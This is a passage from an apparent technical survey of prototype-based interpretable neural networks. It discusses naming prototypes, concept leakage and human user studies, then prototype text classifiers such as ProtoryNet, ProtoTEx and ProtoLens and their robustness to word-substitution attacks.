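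*AVION* (2026) does something similar for aerial photographs but has a language model write the descriptions. It compares each description with the average image features of the class, drops poor matches and gives better matches more weight. Training then moves the photographs' features toward the resulting text prototype. In a bird classifier, this filter could drop the description "black wing" for a species with brown wings.

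*LAGO* (2026) also builds class prototypes from generated descriptions of parts, attributes and textures. The descriptions stay fixed. For each image, the method combines the prototypes of the most likely classes into a new prototype and uses it to refine the match.

These prototypes consist of words from the start, but each one represents a whole class by averaging its phrases, which blurs them together. If "black wing" is at (1, 0) and "white belly" at (0, 1), their average, rescaled to length 1, is (0.71, 0.71). An image that matches only the wing has a cosine similarity of 0.71 to this prototype, and so does an image that matches only the belly. Because the prototype is mixed by design, a user can't tell from the score which phrase matched, even though they can read every phrase that went into it.

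*Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025) keeps one prototype for each concept in a list written by a language model or by people. The paper includes a test, on images of four digits, of whether such prototypes learn the right meaning. Each digit was given its correct label plus two random ones, and ten prototypes were trained using only a classification loss. Most prototypes ended up matching their own digit. But the wrong labels were random, so they tended to cancel out. If a vision-language model regularly labels crows' tails as black wings, training could build that error into the prototype.

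### Checking a name by changing the photograph

A vision-language model describes what it detects in a patch, which may not be what the prototype responds to. For example, "black wing" may best describe all ten patches even though the prototype's score depends on their sheen. The prototype may even be responding to something outside the displayed region, as Pardyl and colleagues acknowledge for DisParQ.

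A better test is to treat the name as a prediction. If "black wing" is right, the score should drop when the wing is no longer black and stay about the same when something else changes. Nauta and colleagues' method of altering one visual property at a time works on this principle, but it changes the whole photograph. To test a name, one would alter only the part in question. With invented scores, the outcome might be:

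| Change | Expected if the name is right | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 5.0 |
| Wing recolored brown | Large drop | 4.7 |
| Black tail recolored brown | Little change | 4.9 |
| Sheen on the wing removed | Little change | 2.1 |

The name "black wing" would describe the patches correctly but mislabel the prototype, which responds to the sheen. The test works only if the edits look natural and someone thinks to test the sheen.

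Wittenmayer and colleagues ran a related test on the output side of the network. They connected their model to a language model that writes captions, then switched off the concepts whose names related to an object. If the names are right, the object should disappear from the caption. Cats disappeared from 78.0% of the captions that had mentioned them and trains from 76.9%, but forks from only 24%. Removing the CLIP direction for the word itself worked for 18.6% of the cat captions, 6.2% of the train captions and 61.9% of the fork captions. The information about forks was evidently spread over concepts with other names. The test shows what a concept contributes to the caption but doesn't show what in the image activates it.

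### When a correct label is not the whole story

A unit trained on thousands of correct answers for "black wing" can give the right answer every time and still carry other information. Researchers call this leakage, and it means that supervised training doesn't settle what a unit means.

Suppose two species both have black wings. The unit outputs 0.90 for one species and 0.95 for the other. Both values mean "yes", so the unit is always right. But the next layer can tell the species apart by checking whether the value is above 0.925. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines this kind of leakage as

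$$I(\hat C_i;Y)>I(C_i;Y),$$

where $I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another, $\hat C_i$ is the unit's output, $C_i$ is the true attribute and $Y$ is the class. In the example, the true attribute reveals nothing about which of the two species it is, while the output reveals it completely.

*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) illustrates leakage with a unit for "young" that also encodes the name of a basketball team, which helps the model predict that a person is male. Leakage is hard to notice because it doesn't reduce accuracy. Accuracy that is too high is one warning sign, and *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures leakage as the accuracy above the best achievable from the true attributes. If the true attributes allow at most 80% accuracy and the model reaches 88%, the extra eight points must come from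 information outside the named attributes.

*Measuring What Matters* (2026) measured how much more the predicted attributes revealed about the class than the true ones did. The excess was 0.052 for an ordinary concept bottleneck and 0.108 for ProbCBM, a version that represents attributes as probability distributions. ECBM scored only 0.002, but this doesn't show that its concepts are trustworthy, because it predicts the class directly from the image and its concepts don't have to carry extra information.

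Colamonaco and colleagues round every attribute to yes or no, which removes the difference between 0.90 and 0.95. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) calls this rounding an ad hoc remedy. A rounded unit could still signal a species by giving the wrong answer for it, but this would at least lower the measured attribute accuracy.

Named prototypes can have the same problem. Huy and colleagues' network passes exact similarity scores to its last layer, so a score for "lung fluid" could also reveal which hospital took the X-ray. Carballo-Castro and colleagues suggest that predicting attributes with prototypes could help researchers understand and reduce leakage, but they did not test this.

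### Barb, feather, wing or bird

Even a prototype with a clear meaning can have several correct names, because parts contain smaller parts. Part annotations don't settle which name to use, because they reflect the level of detail that one dataset's makers happened to choose. Pardyl and colleagues note that annotated parts may be coarser than what their network learns.

The Concept Foundation Model names concepts at several levels and records how they are related. It counts concept $u$ as a parent of concept $v$ if $u$ is active in at least 75% of the patches where $v$ is active, weighted by how strongly $v$ responds. Suppose "feather" is active in four patches with strengths of 4, 3, 2 and 1. If "wing" is active in the first three, the weighted share is 9/10 and "wing" becomes a parent. If "wing" is active only in the first two, the share is 7/10, which is too low. In the real model, "alloy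 wheels" comes under "motor car", and "rim" under "alloy wheels".

A language model judged 1,000 of these pairs. It rated both concepts as consistent in 727, but could identify which concept was more general in only 376. The Concept Foundation Model had the direction right in 300 of those 376, so overall the relations are often sensible.

The best name for a prototype covers what it responds to and nothing else. Testing the imagined prototype on photographs of brown wings and black tails would show whether it stands for wings, for black or only for black wings. The classifier's weights can also help. If the prototype counts toward just one species, "wing" is an incomplete name, because every bird in the dataset has wings and the prototype must respond to something narrower.

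### Whether a prototype needs a name

Some researchers see no need to name every prototype. Ma and colleagues hope prototype networks will help people discover new knowledge, and an expert may recognize a new pattern before anyone has named it. Insisting on a name could do harm, as with "pigs knuckles", because a wrong word can mislead people more than an unlabeled picture.

People can also recognize a prototype from pictures. Pardyl and colleagues showed 120 participants prototypes and asked which of four regions in a new image each one corresponded to. Participants chose correctly 69% of the time for DisParQ, 60% for PIP-Net and 53% for the Concept Foundation Model, compared with 25% for guessing. DisParQ learns without any text, so a prototype can be recognizable without language in training. But finding the right region is easier than knowing which of its properties make it match the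 prototype.

Elhadri and colleagues object that even several clear examples leave users to work out what a prototype means. Two doctors may look at the same patches and interpret them differently, and without words neither would notice the disagreement. A doctor also can't look up an unnamed pattern in a textbook, mention it in a report or tell a colleague when to distrust it.

This objection to leaving prototypes unnamed is strong in everyday use but weaker in research, where experts can first check whether they mean the same thing. They could independently sort new patches by whether they show the pattern. If they agree, a provisional label such as "pattern 12" will do until someone finds a better term. If they disagree, a name chosen by one of them won't help the others.

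## What people can do with prototype explanations

A prototype that nobody can name may still be useful if its pictures help people notice when the network is wrong. Researchers can only find out by testing this with people, and Elhadri and colleagues note that the field has not agreed on how. Results so far seem to conflict. Participants accepted more than half of ProtoPNet's wrong answers in one test but predicted its decisions 96% of the time in another.

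### Telling right predictions from wrong ones

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran the first tests of ProtoPNet and ProtoTree with human participants. They recruited 50 people for each test through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. For comparison, they also tested two methods that explain predictions with heat maps: Grad-CAM, a post-hoc method, and BagNet, a network that adds up evidence from small image regions. All the methods classified birds, and the researchers hid the species names so that participants had to rely on the explanations rather than their knowledge of birds.

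In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and rated how confident they were that the prediction was right. For ProtoPNet, the explanation showed prototypes beside the image regions they matched, and participants also rated how similar each pair looked. In another task, participants saw four predictions for the same photograph, each with its own explanation, and chose the prediction they thought was right, so random guessing would succeed 25% of the time.

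| Method | Right predictions accepted | Wrong predictions accepted | Right prediction chosen from four |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% |

Kim and colleagues attribute the high acceptance of wrong predictions to confirmation bias, the tendency to read evidence as support for a conclusion one has already been given. They may be right, but every participant saw explanations, so the test can't show that the explanations caused the trust. People may assume that a computer is usually right. ProtoPNet did slightly better than the other methods in this test. People accepted its right predictions about 20 percentage points more often than its wrong ones, compared with a difference of only three points for ProtoTree.

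When people chose among four species, they did clearly worse with ProtoPNet than with Grad-CAM, the kind of post-hoc method that prototype networks were supposed to improve on. The figures in the last column come from photographs that the networks classified correctly. When the network was wrong, people using Grad-CAM found the right species only 26.4% of the time, so they had probably been detecting which answer the network favored. Kim and colleagues did not run this version of the task for ProtoPNet or ProtoTree, so it is unknown whether prototypes would help a user find the right answer when the network is wrong.

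People's similarity ratings were almost uncorrelated with ProtoTree's scores (0.06, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no relationship). For ProtoPNet, Kim and colleagues looked for a negative rank correlation and found −0.25 in one task and −0.52 in the other. Neither was statistically significant, but the reported p-values correspond to only about ten data points each, too few to rule out a moderate relationship.

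ProtoTree's poor results do not seem to come from its tree structure. Participants answered 86.5% of the questions correctly in a warm-up exercise with a simple decision tree, but they had trouble with the comparisons at ProtoTree's forks. In another version of the test, participants looked for the first step in ProtoTree's reasoning that they disagreed with, and they still judged whether the prediction was right no better than chance.

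Participants rated their understanding at 3.8 out of 5 after the task and lowered that rating to 3.5 when they learned their results. Even so, they would switch to a network without explanations only if it were more accurate, by an average of 6.2% in low-risk uses and 10.9% in high-risk ones.

### Testing the prototype, the match and the decision separately

Davoodi and colleagues also recruited people through Mechanical Turk, but tested each part of the explanation separately. They compared six part-prototype networks with ACE, a method that finds recurring image regions without labels. One of the six, SPARROW, is a version of ProtoPNet with extra loss terms that should make prototypes narrower and more distinct. The photographs showed birds, cars, and seven groups of dogs, cats and their wild relatives.

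To test the prototypes, the researchers showed participants two prototypes at a time and asked which one marked only identifying parts of the subject. Participants could also answer "both" or "none". To test the matches, the researchers showed a prototype with the region it had matched and asked whether the two were conceptually close. For the decisions, participants saw the ten highest-scoring prototypes for a photograph, each with its relative score and a number for its class, and guessed which class number the network had chosen.

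| Method | Prototypes accepted | Matches judged similar | Decisions predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| TesNet | 95.2% | 43.0% | 92.9% |
| ProtoTree | 89.6% | 35.0% | – |
| ProtoPNet | 65.5% | 40.4% | 96.0% |
| ProtoPool | 61.1% | 31.7% | 48.8% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 60.3% | 35.0% | 89.9% |
| ACE | 53.3% | 30.6% | – |
| SPARROW | 51.8% | 36.7% | 85.4% |

The low scores for matches are the most serious result, because the explanation depends on the claim that "this looks like that". Unimportant prototypes can't explain the low scores, since the researchers chose the ones that mattered most for each photograph.

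A high score from annotators is weaker evidence of good prototypes than it seems. Annotators accepted nearly 90% of ProtoTree's prototypes, but ProtoTree had the lowest purity in Nauta and colleagues' comparison, at 0.13. The networks in the two studies had different backbones, which may explain some of the gap. But the annotators also saw only one picture of each prototype, so they couldn't tell whether it represented a mixture of features.

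Davoodi and colleagues noticed that matches looked especially poor when a network had few prototypes. On the cats and dogs, TesNet reached about 88% accuracy with just seven prototypes, one per class, but the prototypes looked little like the image regions they matched. Correct classification only requires a photograph to be closer to the right prototype than to the other six. For example, a fox's ear could match a prototype of a fox's tail, as long as it is even further from the wolf prototype. Using fewer prototypes therefore shortens the explanation but may make each comparison less convincing.

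### Guess who?

Sinhamahapatra, Heidemann and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models*, had 15 people play a version of "Guess who?". The players saw a network's prototypes for one class and had to pick that class from ten everyday classes. They were right 98% of the time with ProtoPNet's prototypes and 55% of the time with ProtoTree's.

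The classes were very different, so the game was much easier than telling sparrows apart. Some of the prototypes for "snowmobile" showed the whole vehicle. ProtoTree was harder because the prototypes along a path through its tree often come from other classes. When the players knew the class and judged the prototypes one by one, they found only 27% of ProtoPNet's and 20% of ProtoTree's fully useful for identifying it. People can apparently recognize a class from a set of ten pictures even if they don't find most of them fully useful.

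Sinhamahapatra and colleagues also examined prototypes themselves. Five of the ten prototypes for the western grebe, a water bird, showed its neck. A prototype of a snowmobile's skis matched wheels, tracks and entire vehicles. When the researchers cropped a photograph to the grebe's head, two of the three closest prototypes belonged to other species.

Researchers tested ProtoPNet on pictures of simple shapes, so that everyone could agree on what the prototypes ought to be. Every picture in one class contained a cube, a sphere and a cone. ProtoPNet's accuracy was high, but it still learned repeated prototypes and prototypes that covered parts of both a cube and a cone. For another class, all of its prototypes showed the background. Vague prototypes are therefore not just a result of cluttered photographs or of bird species that only experts can tell apart.

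### Why 96% and 54% can both be right

Participants in Davoodi and colleagues' study predicted the network's output, while those in Kim and colleagues' study judged whether the output was correct. A user can predict outputs perfectly and still be bad at judging whether they are correct, because a clear explanation of a wrong answer leads her to the same wrong answer.

The displays differed too. If seven of the ten prototypes in Davoodi and colleagues' test carry the class number 14, two carry 9 and one carries 31, anyone would guess 14, even if a gray square replaced every picture. ProtoPool was harder because each of its prototypes came with three class numbers. The test thus measures whether people can follow the final addition, the only part of the explanation that the design guarantees. The study had no control group that saw only numbers and scores, so it can't show how much the pictures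 contribute. When Ma and colleagues had people choose between two species using ProtoPNet's pictures, the participants did about as well as chance.

The 96% also applies only to photographs for which the ten displayed prototypes were enough to produce the network's decision. Only 12% of ProtoPool's decisions stayed the same with ten prototypes, so the test left out most of them. Users of a real system would also encounter the excluded photographs.

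Davoodi and colleagues argue that *HIVE* is a poor test of prototype networks, for several reasons:

- It covers only two such networks and one dataset.
- It asks for ratings on a scale, although people may understand the points on the scale differently.
- It groups the prototypes by class and hides their scores, although the network uses all of them and their scores.
- It displays ProtoPNet's usual rectangles, which can cover far more than the region that was active. Davoodi and colleagues outlined the most active region instead.

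The objection to the ratings is fair, and it makes the correlation of 0.06 weaker evidence. It does not affect the task in which participants picked one of four predictions. Grouping by class suits ProtoPNet better than the criticism implies, because at its initial weights the network predicts the species whose own ten prototypes have the highest total score. Hiding the scores removes information, but it also forces people to look at the pictures. A test of the explanation as published should include the rectangles, because ProtoPNet shows them to users.

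The greatest strength of Kim and colleagues' test is that it included wrong predictions, since users mainly need an explanation to decide whether to believe the network's prediction. Davoodi and colleagues' separate tests are better for finding which part of an explanation fails. The two teams disagreed about method, but both found that the networks' measure of similarity differs from people's judgments.

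### Tests with doctors and other experts

Nearly all these participants were amateurs, who can't reasonably be expected to see what a specialist sees. A few studies from 2025 and 2026 asked medical professionals or students instead.

Song, Sethi and colleagues (2026), in *ProtoSSL*, adapted Davoodi and colleagues' design for electrocardiograms, recordings of the heart's electrical activity. Their network first learns 1,000 prototypes from unlabeled recordings and only afterwards assigns some of them to each diagnosis. They compared it with a prototype network trained directly on the diagnoses. Seven final-year medical students judged 20 cases without knowing which network had produced which explanation:

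| | Prototypes learned without labels | Prototypes learned from diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype is a good example of the diagnosis | 91.4% | 66.4% |
| Prototype and new recording match convincingly | 82.9% | 67.9% |

The reported p-value of 0.0156 is the lowest this test can give with seven people, so all seven must have preferred the first network on both questions. That network was slightly less accurate, with an AUROC of 0.881 against 0.900 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). Song and colleagues suggest that training on labels selects patterns that help to classify but are less typical of the disease. This fits the earlier observation that ProtoPNet's objective doesn't reward prototypes for having a clear meaning.

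The students accepted far more matches than Davoodi and colleagues' participants did. Their expertise may have contributed, but so may the question they were asked. A student can find two recordings convincing as examples of the same diagnosis without knowing which wave the network compared. Both networks had classified every case correctly, so the study doesn't show whether the students would have noticed an error.

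Radiologists were less impressed. *An explainable-by-design end-to-end AI framework based on prototypical part learning* describes a ProtoPNet that separates benign from malignant lesions in breast tomosynthesis, a kind of X-ray that shows the breast in thin slices. Two experienced radiologists rated its explanations from 1 to 5. The table counts ratings of 3 or more:

| | Radiologist 1 | Radiologist 2 |
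|---|---|---|
| Benign prototypes clinically relevant | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Malignant prototypes clinically relevant | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Matches that fit the radiologist's idea of similarity | 14 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| Classifications trusted because of the explanation | 13 of 22 | 7 of 22 |

One of them remarked that parts of the explanations did not fit the signs radiologists learn to read. The network had a balanced accuracy of only 70%, so their low trust was reasonable, and a better network might have better prototypes. In *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025), the pattern was reversed. A radiologist accepted about 88% of a ProtoPNet's malignant prototypes but only half of the benign ones. These figures come from one or two judges and a handful of prototypes, so they are weak evidence about ProtoPNet in general. They do show that experts, too, can reject prototypes and that two experts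 can disagree about the same ones.

These ratings don't show whether explanations improve anyone's work, but Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) measured this directly in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*. They adapted ProtoPNet to estimate a fetus's age from an ultrasound image of its head. Nine sonographers and an obstetrician in training then estimated age from 65 images, first unaided, then with the network's estimate, and finally with both the estimate and the prototypes.

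The clinicians' average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 when they saw the network's estimate, and to 14.3 when they also saw the prototypes. The second improvement is not statistically significant. Nicolson and colleagues used a test meant for separate groups of people, which can miss differences within the same group, but the improvement is also not significant in a paired test on their published figures (p ≈ 0.35). The network's own average error was 9.4 days, so the clinicians would have been more accurate if they had always used its estimate.

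Individual clinicians' results varied widely around the average. With prototypes, two clinicians improved by 7.1 days each, while two others got worse by 4.4 and 4.6 days. Neither age nor experience predicted who would benefit. The clinicians who said afterwards that the explanations had helped were generally the ones who had improved, so they apparently had some sense of whether the prototypes were useful. Clinicians became slightly more confident with prototypes, but they did not trust the network more.

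In the comments, one clinician complained that the boxes often had no relation to the test image and sometimes marked the back of the skull and sometimes the front. Another couldn't understand why the network compared an image with fetuses of completely different ages. Nicolson and colleagues had deliberately let prototypes count toward several ages, because neighboring age groups share features. They had also shortened the explanations, with four prototypes accounting for 80% of the network's reasoning on average, up from 42%, so length was probably not the main obstacle. But the stages came in a fixed order, so the effect of the prototypes can't be separated from the effect of practice.

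*Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a more favorable result. It tested two groups of 25 people with a program that drives a car in a racing game, using typical driving situations as prototypes rather than parts of an image. The prototypes helped people anticipate when the program would fail but didn't make them more confident overall. Whole situations may be easier to interpret than small patches, and spotting failures is arguably the more important skill.

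### A test of whether people agree on names

None of these tests measured whether people give the same prototype the same name. Participants who used YoursProtoP to split mixed prototypes sorted patches into concepts they called only A and B. Participants didn't need words to locate a prototype in a new image, as in Pardyl and colleagues' study, or to choose which of two explanations better suited an image, as in *ProDG* (2026).

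In *Tell me why*, Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues (2025) ran a user study on bird photographs to understand how consistent their network's prototypes were. But a prototype's matches can be consistent even if people would not independently give them the same name.

The closest earlier work is *Interactive Naming for Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2018), in which annotators grouped and named the important activations of a network that had no prototypes. For most activations, either all the annotators gave a name or none did. When their groupings differed, it was often because one annotator made finer distinctions than another, though some differences made no sense.

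A similar test for prototypes could work like this:

1. Choose prototypes at random from those the classifier uses. For each, show ten patches drawn from all its strong matches, because the ten best can make it look more uniform than it is.
2. Ask 20 people to describe what the patches have in common in a few words. Let them answer "nothing in particular".
3. Have other people, who haven't seen the patches, group the answers that mean the same thing.
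4. Give the most common name to new participants. Show them two new patches at a time and ask which one the prototype scores higher.

If $N$ people see a prototype and $n_i$ of them give name $i$, the chance that two randomly chosen people agree is

$$A=\frac{\sum_i n_i(n_i-1)}{N(N-1)} .$$

Suppose 14 of 20 people write "black wing", three write "wing" and three find nothing in common. If the last three count as agreeing with nobody, $A$ is (182 + 6)/380, or about 0.49. If the judges in step 3 decide that "wing" and "black wing" mean the same, $A$ rises to 272/380, or about 0.72. The test should report both values, since the difference measures how much of the disagreement is only about the level of detail.

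Agreement alone would not show that a name is right. Twenty people might all write "bird", which is true of every patch and so doesn't identify what the prototype responds to. They might also all write "black wing" for a prototype that responds to sheen. Step 4 would reveal both errors if the pairs include near misses such as a brown wing or a black tail. People should choose correctly nearly every time with a good name and about half the time with a useless one.

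Even a consistent prototype might play little part in telling classes apart. On FunnyBirds, a dataset of computer-drawn birds, Turbé and colleagues found that PIP-Net's prototypes were very consistent, but its explanations scored zero on a measure of whether they reflect the features that distinguish the classes. People would therefore have to interpret consistency results together with the classifier's weights and tests that alter the image.

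The test would be cheap to run on bird images. If each answer in step 2 takes half a minute, 20 people could each name 100 prototypes in about 17 hours total. At the $12 an hour that Kim and colleagues paid, that would cost roughly $200. For medical images, the participants would have to be doctors, whose time costs far more.

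## Prototypes in text classifiers and language models

A prototype in a text classifier consists of words, so users don't have to guess what it shows, as they might with a small crop from an image. But reading a prototype such as "The performances were excellent" doesn't tell them whether the network matched its topic, tone or grammatical form, so the concept behind it may still be hard to name.

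### One film review, three sizes of prototype

Prototype networks for text also begin with a backbone, usually a pretrained language model that turns text into lists of numbers. The designer decides how much text each list covers. A film review might read, "I expected to hate this film. The acting is superb. Sadly, the plot makes no sense."

If prototypes stand for whole documents, the network compares a review with another complete review, which might praise the actors and complain about the music. If they stand for sentences, it can compare "The acting is superb" with "The performances were excellent". A prototype can also stand for a span of a few words, which helps when one sentence contains both praise and a complaint. Smaller units are easier to compare but lose context. "I expected to hate this film" sounds negative on its own, even when the review goes on to praise the film.

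Suppose "The acting is superb" matches the prototype "The performances were excellent" with a score of 0.90. Most people would call the prototype "praise for the acting". Changing one property of the sentence at a time, with invented scores, could give a different answer:

| Sentence | Property changed | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The acting is superb. | – | 0.90 |
| The acting is dreadful. | Tone | 0.84 |
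| What superb acting! | Grammar | 0.87 |
| The scenery is superb. | Topic | 0.31 |

This prototype stands for remarks about acting, whether kind or unkind. Checking this is easier than with photographs, because a sentence usually still reads naturally after swapping a word, while recoloring a wing may make a bird look unnatural.

### ProSeNet and whole texts

Ming and colleagues introduced ProSeNet in 2019. It applies ProtoPNet's scheme to whole sequences, with similar loss terms and projection. An encoder turns each text into a single list of numbers, which the network compares with prototypes of complete texts.

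Hong, Baek and Wang (2020), in *Interpretable Text Classification Via Prototype Trajectory*, show how it classifies a short restaurant review that praises the food, the staff and the atmosphere. The three prototypes on display have similarities of 0.86, 0.68 and 0.50 and weights of 1.58, 1.23 and 2.82, so the total is

$$0.86\times1.58+0.68\times1.23+0.50\times2.82\approx3.61 .$$

A total above zero means "positive". The arithmetic is as easy to check as ProtoPNet's, but the first prototype is a review that praises the food and decor, calls the place a little pricey and then praises the salmon. A user can't tell which of these remarks counted.

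ProSeNet's developers tested it on texts of fewer than 25 words, but it was less accurate on longer ones. On Amazon product reviews, Hong and colleagues measured its accuracy at 90.8% for texts that short and 87.3% for longer texts. On IMDB film reviews, ProSeNet reached 86.3%, below the 87.7% of a simple classifier based on word counts.

A prototype that is a whole text can also be readable without recognizably resembling the input it matches. ProSeNet, for example, wrongly classified a complaint about a car repair as positive. The closest prototypes were reviews of a supermarket, a coffee shop and a fried chicken meal, with similarities of 0.72 to 0.73. Hong and colleagues picked this case to illustrate errors in a rival network, so it isn't typical.

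### ProtoryNet and the path through a document

Hong and colleagues' own network, ProtoryNet, compares sentences instead. Its encoder turns each sentence into 512 numbers $\mathbf e_t$, and the similarity to prototype $\mathbf p_k$ is $\exp(-d(\mathbf e_t,\mathbf p_k)/10)$, where $d$ is the Euclidean distance. For each sentence, the network sets all but the highest similarity to zero. A four-sentence review therefore becomes a sequence of at most four different prototypes. An LSTM, a network that processes a sequence step by step and carries information forward, turns this sequence into a prediction.

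The loss has three terms:

$$L=L_{\text{acc}}+\alpha\,\sigma(\delta-d_{\min})+\beta\,\frac1M\sum_{t=1}^{M}\min_k d(\mathbf e_t,\mathbf p_k).$$

The first term is the squared prediction error. The second shrinks as the two closest prototypes move further apart than a chosen distance $\delta$, where $d_{\min}$ is the distance between them and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. The third pulls each of the $M$ training sentences and its nearest prototype together. Every ten passes through the data, ProtoryNet projects each prototype onto its nearest training sentence.

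Because the encoder processes each sentence separately, text elsewhere in the document can't affect a match. ProtoryNet thus avoids the problem of ProtoPNet's large receptive fields. But it also misses anything that depends on context, and some matches fail even within a sentence. These come from a network that Hong and colleagues trained on restaurant reviews, where a sentiment score of 1 is fully positive and 0 fully negative:

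| Sentence in the review | Matched prototype | Prototype's sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| "I used to LOVE this place" | "I love this place" | 0.972 |
| "Yes, it's pricey but well worth it" | A complaint about paying that much for poor service | 0.028 |

The first match keeps the topic and most of the words but drops the "used to" that reverses the meaning. The second match has the right topic, price, but the wrong sentiment. Hong and colleagues describe the second sentence as a negative remark about price. The prototype suggests that reading, but the sentence contradicts it.

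When training also updates the encoder, ProtoryNet is 88.1% to 96.2% accurate on six datasets of reviews. Its accuracy is on average 1.9 percentage points lower than that of DistilBERT, a compact language model without prototypes. On IMDB, ProtoryNet is 91.4% accurate.

ProtoryNet lacks the one property that ProtoPNet's design guarantees, a final step that anyone can check, because its LSTM's calculation is opaque. That calculation has a large effect on accuracy. When Hong and colleagues averaged the sentiment scores of the matched prototypes instead, accuracy on IMDB fell to 60.2%. Logistic regression on the sequence of scores reached 85.9%. A user who takes the displayed path as the whole reason for a prediction will often misunderstand how the network uses it.

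### Pruning to a list that fits on a page

ProtoryNet starts with 200 prototypes but needs very few. On Amazon reviews, 92 of them were never the best match for any validation sentence, while one was the best match for more than 40% of sentences. Hong and colleagues remove every prototype whose share of best matches falls below a threshold, then retrain the rest of the network with the encoder and remaining prototypes fixed. With a threshold of 0.5%, only 14 prototypes remained and accuracy stayed at 91.8%.

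The other datasets needed 7 to 23 prototypes, including 8 for IMDB. The researchers suspect that the diversity term creates the surplus by pushing prototypes apart and into regions that contain no sentences. A person can read the whole list in a minute, but not 2,000 bird patches. However, eight prototypes can't describe everything people write about films, so each has to match a wide range of sentences. Davoodi and colleagues noticed the same tradeoff in images, where networks with few prototypes produced less convincing matches.

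Hong and colleagues surveyed 111 people, 42 of whom described themselves as non-technical. Participants read a sentence or review and picked the prototype that matched it best. The options were the network's choice, two random prototypes and "none of the above". Participants agreed with ProtoryNet significantly more often than with ProSeNet. In a second task, they looked for the bad match that led to a wrong prediction. Technical participants did better with ProtoryNet, but for the others the difference was not significant. The first task is fairly easy because the alternatives are random, so a shared topic or tone is often enough to identify the network's choice. It therefore doesn't test whether people know which property the network matched.

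In one bad match, ProtoryNet paired the sentence "Unbelievable!", which follows a complaint about an $800 repair, with the prototype "but eh". That prototype has a mildly positive score of 0.683. Its words are ordinary English, but it is hard to say what it stands for.

Hong and colleagues suggest that linguistics could help, citing Panther and Köpcke, who argue that a prototypical sentence is an affirmative statement with its subject in the nominative case and its verb in the active voice and indicative mood. ProtoryNet does not yet enforce these conditions, and several of its prototypes violate them. "I won't be going back" is negative, and another prototype begins with a passive clause, "The steak was cooked perfectly." Enforcing the conditions might make prototypes easier to read, but the conditions concern only grammar, so "Food was terrible" and "Food was wonderful" both satisfy them.

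### ProtoTEx and resistance to altered words

ProtoTEx, which Das and colleagues introduced in 2022 and applied to detecting propaganda, returned to prototypes of whole examples. Sourati, Deshpande and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Text Classification*, drew on it and other designs to test whether prototypes make text classifiers harder to fool. Their network minimizes

$$L=L_{\text{ce}}+\lambda_cL_c+\lambda_iL_i-\lambda_sL_s .$$

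$L_{\text{ce}}$ is the classification loss. $L_c$ and $L_i$, both taken from ProtoPNet's 2017 forerunner, keep texts and prototypes close to one another. $L_s$ is the average distance between prototypes, and it is subtracted so that training pushes them apart.

They attacked the network with five programs that misspell words or replace them with similar ones, trying to change the classification without changing the meaning. They tested three backbones on three datasets, and the prototype network was harder to fool in all 45 comparisons. On film reviews with the language model BERT, for example, one program's success rate fell from 82.5% to 42.8%. Another program's rate fell from 99.9% but was still 79.8%.

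Training on altered texts generally helped more than adding prototypes, although it requires extra data. Prototypes also gave less protection when Sourati and colleagues used few of them or forced the texts into tight clusters around them. Designers who want a small set of prototypes that closely match the texts may therefore have to accept a less robust network.

These tests measure only whether the predicted label stays the same. The explanation may still change, as in Hoffmann and colleagues' bird experiments. For example, a classifier could still label a review positive after misspellings are added but match it to a different prototype.

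### ProtoLens and extracted spans

*Advancing Interpretability in Text Classification through Prototype Learning* (Wei and Zhu, 2024) describes ProtoLens, a network that searches for evidence within sentences. The published version appeared in 2025 as *ProtoLens*.

ProtoLens first cuts a text into overlapping pieces of a few words, with five words working best, and compares each piece with each prototype. A small network then uses these similarities to estimate where in the text the best evidence for a prototype lies. It describes the place by a center $\mu$ and a width $\sigma$, and gives position $x$ the weight

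$$m(x)=\min\!\Big(\max\!\Big(\frac{R+\sigma-|\mu-x|}{R},\,0\Big),\,1\Big).$$

With $\sigma=3$ and $R=4$, positions up to three steps from the center count fully, a position five steps away counts half, and positions seven or more steps away don't count. The encoder then processes the text again with these weights applied, and logistic regression adds up the prototypes' similarities. Since the weights suppress everything outside the span, the displayed words should match what the network used much more closely than ProtoPNet's rectangles do.

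ProtoLens replaces projection with a step that moves each prototype, during training, toward the average of the three most similar sentences in a pool of typical training sentences. These three sentences serve as the prototype's explanation. The loss combines the classification error with a term for locating the spans and a term meant to keep the prototypes different. As printed, the last term sums $1-\cos(\mathbf p_i,\mathbf p_j)$ over all pairs. Minimizing that sum would pull the prototypes together, so the formula probably contains a sign error.

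In one of Wei and Zhu's examples, ProtoLens correctly classifies a review of a crime comedy as positive:

| Span in the review | What the prototype's sentences say | Similarity | Weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "highly entertaining flick" | The film is entertaining | 0.708 | 0.985 | 0.697 |
| "some great actors playing these characters" | The acting is good | 0.730 | 0.931 | 0.680 |
| "crime comedy that's often very funny" | The film is funny | 0.549 | 0.247 | 0.136 |

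These matches are convincing. In a negative review of a disaster film, however, ProtoLens extracts "ended up watching it the whole 2 hours" and matches it to a prototype about films that are hard to sit through. One of that prototype's three sentences is about a viewer who stopped halfway. The similarity is 0.676, slightly higher than for the same review's complaint about cheap special effects. The span and the sentence are both about how much of a film someone watched, but they report opposite facts. ProtoLens counts the span as evidence against the film, though a viewer who stays to the end may well have enjoyed it.

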